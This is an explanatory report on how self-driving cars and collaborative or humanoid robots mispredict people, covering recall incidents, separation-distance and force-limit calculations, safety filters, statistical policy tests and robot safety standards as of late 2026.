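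In this crash, the Cruise car's model of the other driver was wrong, and the car responded by stopping in the wrong place. The police put most of the fault on the other driver for speeding in a turning lane. Still, a car at 40 mph has to slow down sharply to make an ordinary right turn, so the driver's speed was evidence against the prediction that he or she would turn. A planner that gave more weight to the chance of the driver going straight might have cleared the junction instead of stopping. Cruise reported that its next software version would have chosen a path that avoided the crash, and that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind.

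A second Cruise recall concerns drivers and cyclists who closely approached its cars from behind. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), the company gives three possible reasons for unexpected braking: a wrong prediction of the follower's path, less precise sensor readings at close range, and a mistaken response to something ahead. NHTSA had opened its investigation after three rear-end collisions, all with a safety driver on board. The report doesn't match the collisions to the causes, so it's unclear how many, if any, involved a failed partner model. Cruise also told NHTSA that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers.

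Some prediction errors are mostly about how an object will move, not what a person intends. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle, partly in the next lane. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same truck. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes both collisions to a wrong prediction of how the towed truck would move. Both were at low speed and injured nobody. But the repetition shows a risk that human drivers don't pose to the same degree, because one wrong model can cause the same crash many times when every car in a fleet uses the same software.

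A car can also endanger people by breaking a rule they rely on. US school buses have flashing red lights and a folding stop sign to hold back traffic while children cross. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its sign. A child who knows the rule would expect the car to stay stopped, so the error makes the child's model of the car wrong, whether or not the car's own predictions were at fault.

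### The freeway suspension of November 2026

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Potter describes the two events behind the order in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a stretch of US Route 101 closed for construction. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them. It reported no collisions or injuries.

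Similar incidents had occurred in the spring. The Washington Times (2026) reports that cars entered construction zones around Phoenix six times in April, five of them on one day, and that seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for these incidents: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

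Failing to recognise a closed lane is an error about the road rather than a person. The other cause might involve a partner model, for instance if a car crossed the cones to avoid a driver it wrongly expected to cut in. The recall's defect description doesn't identify the other hazards. The department describes the November entries as part of a continuing pattern, but the published accounts give no technical cause for them.

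The encounter with the Highway Patrol looks more like a failure to understand people. A driver who sees patrol cars holding back traffic infers that the officers want everyone to stay behind them. The cause of the mistake is unknown, but the Waymo car may have missed that intention, or its software may have recognised the patrol cars and still chosen the wrong manoeuvre. The officer had to drive in front of the moving car to correct it.

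By contrast, Waymo's own safety analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The company also found 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

An independent study supports the general result. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, based on about 50 million miles. But MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua that Waymo's figures are hard to interpret because its software and vehicles keep changing.

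The suspension is compatible with the low crash rate. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California only in November 2025 and stopped them for about two months from May 2026, so freeways probably account for a small part of the 270 million miles, and construction zones for even less. The average crash rate over so many miles can be low even if the cars handle one rare situation badly, just as the Overcooked agents scored well but failed simple tests.

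The figures also don't measure how good Waymo's models of people are. A car that watches in all directions, keeps to the speed limit and can't be impaired by alcohol would have fewer crashes than human drivers even if its predictions of what people will do were only average. To judge those predictions, researchers would need to know how often they were wrong and how much room for error the car had left in those cases.

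### Stand-offs and stalled cars

On December 6, 2025, three Waymo cars blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco, and residents couldn't drive out. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* describes a video in which two of the cars seem to have touched and a third, coming the other way, has stopped. A Waymo employee came to the scene.

ABC30 does not report a cause. The cars may have broken a tie in the same way, which is more likely when both run the same software and nothing determines which should go first. But the two cars may equally have stopped because they had touched, and the third because they were in its way. In that case, a collision would have caused the stand-off, rather than a failure to coordinate who went first.

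Two weeks later, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of junctions, where other drivers had to swerve round them. Stopping there was dangerous, although the article mentions no injuries.

It is unclear whether a partner model failed. Without traffic lights, drivers have to work out from each other's movements who goes next, and a car that can't predict this may wait too long. However, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, and links the incident to the cars' dependence on remote staff. It warns that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake or a fire. Such a blockage could harm people even if no car hits them.

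### Injuries from industrial robots

Many workplace robot injuries happen when a worker enters a robot's cell, the enclosed area where it operates, to do maintenance. A conventional industrial robot repeats a programmed movement and makes no predictions about people, so a wrong partner model is usually not the cause when it strikes a technician.

When a wrong model leads to injury, it is often the worker's model of the robot. A robot waiting for its next part can look exactly like one that is switched off, so a technician may reach in to clear a jam and trigger the next movement. Better predictions of human behaviour would not help unless the robot could also detect the technician and stop. Such injuries are therefore weak evidence of how well robots that predict people would work beside them. To count failures of those predictions, accident investigators would need to record what the robot's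 software predicted the person would do, as well as where the person was standing.

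## Whether physical safeguards make coordination failures harmless

Safety engineers deal with bad partner models by making the machine slow down, stop or limit its force whatever the person does, so that its wrong predictions waste time instead of causing injuries. For example, a robot that always stops before touching a worker in its way delays them both by a few seconds but doesn't hurt anyone.

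Physical safeguards are attractive because prediction errors will not disappear. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. If a safeguard caught every dangerous mistake, each one would only make the robot pause.

Factories already rely on physical safeguards. The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. In 2016 a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, set out how robots could work beside people without a fence. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed most of it, according to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because safety depends on the whole application, including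 whether the arm is holding something dangerous such as a knife.

*Cobots vs Industrial Robots* (Singh, 2026) lists three collaborative methods in the 2025 edition: hand guiding (an operator moves the arm directly), speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. Only the last two could make a bad partner model harmless.

### Keeping enough distance to stop

Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough from a person that it can always stop before they touch. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the protective distance from ISO/TS 15066 as a sum:

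S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

S_h is how far the person travels while the robot reacts and stops, S_r is how far the robot travels while it reacts, and S_s is its stopping distance. C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks straight at a robot at 1.6 m/s, the constant the specification uses in place of a measured speed, and the robot moves towards them at 1 m/s. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives plausible values for a small arm: 0.08 seconds to react, 0.15 seconds to stop, and the margins shown here. If the robot brakes evenly, the sum is as follows.

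| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × (0.08 + 0.15) | 0.368 |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 1 × 0.08 | 0.080 |
| Robot's stopping distance | ½ × 1 × 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Reach into the monitored area | | 0.080 |
| Position errors | 0.02 + 0.02 | 0.040 |
| Total | | 0.643 |

The robot therefore has to begin to stop when the person is about 64 centimetres away. Equipment that reacts and stops more slowly needs far more room. Himmelsbach and colleagues calculate a distance of 2.92 metres, without margins, for a robot moving at 2.5 m/s. Their figures correspond to half a second to react and another half second to stop.

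The distance is the same whether the person is reaching for a part, squeezing past or not looking, so the calculation needs no guess about what they want. But it assumes they approach no faster than 1.6 m/s. In the example, someone running at the robot at 2.5 m/s would reach it after about 0.2 seconds, while it was still moving at roughly 0.2 m/s. A reaching hand can also move faster than a walking body. For hands and arms, a related standard uses 2 m/s, as Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

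The method also assumes that a sensor detects the person in time. Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe monitoring by external observer systems built into the robot's work area. A hospital corridor or a private kitchen usually has no such system, so a mobile robot there would have to rely on its own sensors, which can't detect someone around a corner.

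In practice the robot slows down before it has to stop. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells with a laser scanner that watches an inner protective field and an outer warning field. If the protective field ends at distance d₀ and the warning field at d₁, the robot's speed at distance d between them is

v = v_nom (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀),

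where v_nom is its normal speed. Halfway through the warning field, the robot moves at half speed. Once a person crosses into the protective field, it stops.

### How predictions come back in

The distance is safe because it is based on a worst-case assumption, but that assumption also makes the robot repeatedly stop for people who were never going to touch it. Engineers therefore try to shorten the distance, usually by assuming something more specific about the person.

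*Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes that a person moves at no more than 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. That assumption would shorten the distance in the example above from 0.64 to 0.46 metres, and a person walking at an ordinary pace would then use up the margins. ISO/TS 15066 also allows the robot to use the person's measured speed, so someone standing still adds nothing to the distance, although they may start walking a moment later.

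Himmelsbach and colleagues propose dropping the person's travel from the sum if the approaching object is a machine, such as a driverless cart. They use a thermal camera to tell the two apart, treating anything warmer than 24°C as human. If the camera mistakes a cart for a person, the robot slows down unnecessarily. If it mistakes a person for a cart, the 2.92-metre distance shrinks by 1.6 metres. The second mistake is plausible because one of their two cameras gave similar readings for an empty room and for a person 2.5 metres away or more. The other camera, which has a narrower view, could detect a person up to 4 metres away.

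These changes may be reasonable in a particular cell, but each one trades some protection against surprising behaviour for speed, which weakens the claim that a bad model only causes delays.

### Limiting the force of a collision

Power and force limiting allows a robot to touch a person but keeps the contact mild enough not to injure them. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, distinguishes transient contact, in which the robot pushes a body part that is free to move away, from quasi-static contact, in which it clamps a body part, such as a hand against a table. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition lists force and pressure limits for 29 body regions.

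A force limit becomes a speed limit once an engineer models the body as a spring. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes the quantities involved: the maximum force F_max, the stiffness k of the body region, and the effective masses m_r and m_h of the robot and that region. The colliding masses behave like a single mass

μ = m_r m_h / (m_r + m_h),

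and the spring absorbs their energy when ½μv² = F²/(2k). The highest permissible speed is therefore

v_max = F_max / √(μk).

With illustrative values of 280 N for the force limit, 25,000 N/m for stiffness and 40 kg for body mass, an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg may move at up to 0.63 m/s. If a heavy load raises the arm's effective mass to 100 kg, the speed limit falls to 0.33 m/s.

This calculation also shows how a carried load can injure someone at low speed. If the person's back is against a wall, they can't move away, and μ becomes the robot's full 100 kg. At the same 0.33 m/s, the peak force would be about 520 N unless the robot brakes. A sharp corner on the load concentrates the force on a small area of skin, and a pot of hot coffee can burn someone without hitting them hard. The 2025 edition addresses part of this. It calls for rounded edges and soft surfaces, and it requires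 integrators, the firms that install robots, to measure contact forces and pressures. These measurements protect people only if the integrators include the loads the robot will actually carry.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a machine makes people safer only if the machine is harmless where it stops. A car stopped on a road may not be, as the rear-end collisions and the cars stalled in junctions showed. This is an objection to extending the factory argument to cars, not to ISO 10218 itself, which does not apply to road traffic.

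An emergency stop can bring ordinary machinery to rest by cutting the power, but a two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the fail-passive gap. A humanoid has to keep balancing after it stops, so its safe state depends on the same software and motors that may have failed.

Braking too hard can knock a walking robot over. If the command to stop arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before it can stand still. Ding and colleagues built a work cell for a Unitree G1 humanoid with a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it. Mechanical stopping took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds, and they put the worst-case total, from a person crossing the beams to the robot standing still, at about 1.1 seconds.

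In that time a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 metres, more than the shorter side of the 3 by 1.5 metre cell, even without counting the robot's own movement. The researchers also cut the robot's communications in four ways, three times each, and it came to a balanced halt within 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is encouraging, but 12 trials are too few to rule out frequent falls. A robot that fell in one such stop out of five would still have about a 7% chance of getting through all 12 without a fall.

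Ding and colleagues cite a dangerous failure rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for a standard emergency stop that cuts the power to conventional equipment, or about one dangerous failure in 15,500 years of continuous operation. They could not calculate a comparable rate for the humanoid because nobody has established how often its balancing software fails.

The remaining objection is that frequent stops tempt people to switch the safeguard off. There is better evidence that safeguards slow production than that people are tempted to disable them. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) found that a protective zone that grew and shrank with the robot's speed added 11% to production time, or about 53 minutes to an eight-hour job. This was less than the time added by an ordinary method that slows the robot according to distance.

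Himmelsbach and colleagues argue that lost efficiency makes people less willing to accept such robots. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes guidance on preventing workers from bypassing safeguards at stations where they load parts by hand. This suggests the drafters took the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how often workers bypass safeguards or whether they would do so less if the robot had a better partner model. Researchers could find out by comparing how often workers bypass the same safeguard on two robots that predict people with different accuracy.

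### Putting a safety filter around a learned policy

Designers can add a safeguard to a learned policy by having a separate filter correct each movement the policy proposes. The policy can then be as complicated as the designer likes, because the safety argument depends on the filter.

A common kind of filter is the control barrier function. The designer defines a quantity h that is positive when the situation is safe, such as the current distance minus the protective distance. The filter then chooses the action u closest to the proposed action u_p that does not let h shrink too fast:

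minimise ‖u − u_p‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

α sets how quickly the robot may use up its spare distance. If h is 0.36 metres and α is 2 per second, the gap may close at no more than 0.72 m/s. If the person approaches at 0.5 m/s, the robot may approach at up to 0.22 m/s. If the person approaches at 1.6 m/s, the robot has to back away at 0.88 m/s, which may be impossible or may send it towards somebody else.

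In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) designed such a filter to meet the standard. They argue that ordinary filters stop robots unnecessarily because they assume people move at a constant speed. Their filter also uses the person's acceleration to predict how close the person and robot would get if the robot made a worst-case stop. They compared two versions with a standard industrial module, in simulation and on a real UR10e arm. The second version strayed 63% less from the planned path than the first and avoided the first version's excessive evasive movements.

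A filter guards only against the danger its designer encoded in h. It can keep an arm away from a worker's head but won't detect that the robot is standing in a doorway during a fire, or that a patient has mistaken the robot's movement for an offer of support. It also can't make a bad policy useful. If the policy keeps sending the robot where people want to stand, the filter will keep stopping it, which brings back the problems of frequent stops. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (2026) summarizes a stronger argument by Erikk Cass of iMerit, that a robot has already made a mistake if it has to rely on collision avoidance.

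### Testing a policy before anyone meets it

Another approach is to reject unsafe policies before they control a machine. Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025), in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, look for the policy P with the highest expected reward r(P) among those that pass a statistical test. In the form they use in most of their experiments, the condition is

Pr(g(P) ≥ d) ≥ 1 − δ,

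where g(P) is the average score for some desirable behaviour, d is the lowest acceptable score, and δ is the accepted chance of approving a policy that falls short. The procedure has four steps:

1. The designer supplies recorded games, a set of candidate policies, and a list of types that the teammates might be.
2. The algorithm uses part of the recordings to learn how the task works and to pick the most likely type for each teammate.
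3. It uses the rest to estimate how each candidate would have scored, giving more weight to games in which the candidate would probably have acted as the recorded agent did. It then calculates a lower bound on each candidate's true average.
4. It returns the candidate with the highest reward among those whose lower bound is high enough. If none qualifies, it returns "No Solution".

The last option is valuable because ordinary training always produces a policy, whether or not the data justify using it. In a small game where three agents had to choose matching actions, a method that skipped the test picked an unacceptable policy in 10% to 25% of runs, while the method that included it never did. The test requires a lot of data. In a foraging game with more than 31,000 combinations of situation and action, the algorithm needed at least 5,000 recorded games before it regularly approved a policy.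 With 10,000 games and the less strict of two statistical bounds, it approved one about 75% of the time.

The test limits an average, so it does not limit the harm in any one encounter. Suppose g is the share of encounters without a collision and d is 0.999. To show with 95% confidence that collisions occur in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, a designer needs about 3,000 encounters without a collision (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), even when the recordings come from the policy under test. Showing that collisions occur in fewer than one encounter in a million would take about three million encounters without a collision.

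For the guarantee to hold, Zorzi and colleagues also assume that future teammates behave as they did when the data were recorded, and that their choices in a given situation do not depend on which policy the agent follows. A wrong guess about a teammate's type makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. A new kind of teammate is a much more serious problem, because the recordings contain no evidence about how such a teammate behaves.

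Suppose a hospital robot collides with staff in 0.02% of encounters and with visitors in 1%. If visitors make up 5% of the people in the recordings, the overall rate is 0.069%, which is within a limit of 0.1%. On a weekend when half the people in the corridor are visitors, the rate is 0.51%, so the guarantee no longer holds even though the robot's policy has not changed. People who learn that the robot always stops may also step in front of it more often, in which case the recordings no longer represent their behavior, even if the same people are present.

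The experiments do not test these problems. The teammates were programs that followed handwritten rules and did not change between the recordings and the test, and the experiments counted agreement or reward as desirable behaviour, not the absence of injury. The method therefore suits frequent, recoverable failures, such as blocking someone's way, better than rare, dangerous ones, which a physical safeguard should cover.

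### The rules in late 2026

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 turned much of the earlier guidance into requirements. The formulas for the protective distance, for instance, are now in a binding annex. Singh notes that in Europe, a machine that follows the harmonised standard is presumed to meet the law. Older versions are being phased out, with the Slovak edition of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) replacing its predecessor from March 31, 2027.

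The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to replace the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. Where relevant, it also requires autonomous machines to communicate their planned actions in a way operators can understand, which is close to a legal requirement for legibility. It does not require a trial with people who have never encountered the machine.

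ISO 10218 does not cover the robots most likely to meet strangers. Hartmann and colleagues list service robots for the public, medical robots and household products among its exclusions. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots, but not in industrial settings. Existing industrial standards did not cover robots that have to balance, so ISO received a proposal for a new one, ISO 25785-1. In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was still a committee draft. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a European version that began in January 2026. Its scope excludes inherently dangerous loads, such as acids and molten metal.

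China is moving faster on humanoids. Its first six national standards for them take effect on April 1, 2027, and recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). At that speed, a robot that took 1.1 seconds to stop, as in the Siemens cell, could travel up to 55 centimetres before stopping. Most of the other requirements the newspaper describes concern ability, such as grasping rigid objects at least 90% of the time. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft plan to write at least 100 standards by 2028, including some on safety governance.

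None of the tests described in these sources requires people who are new to the robot. Under ISO 10218, integrators measure forces and pressures. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* has testers choose potentially hazardous situations and use a high-speed camera to check that the robot avoids a collision. The nearest requirement in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 is to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which an engineer can do without watching anyone encounter the robot for the first time.
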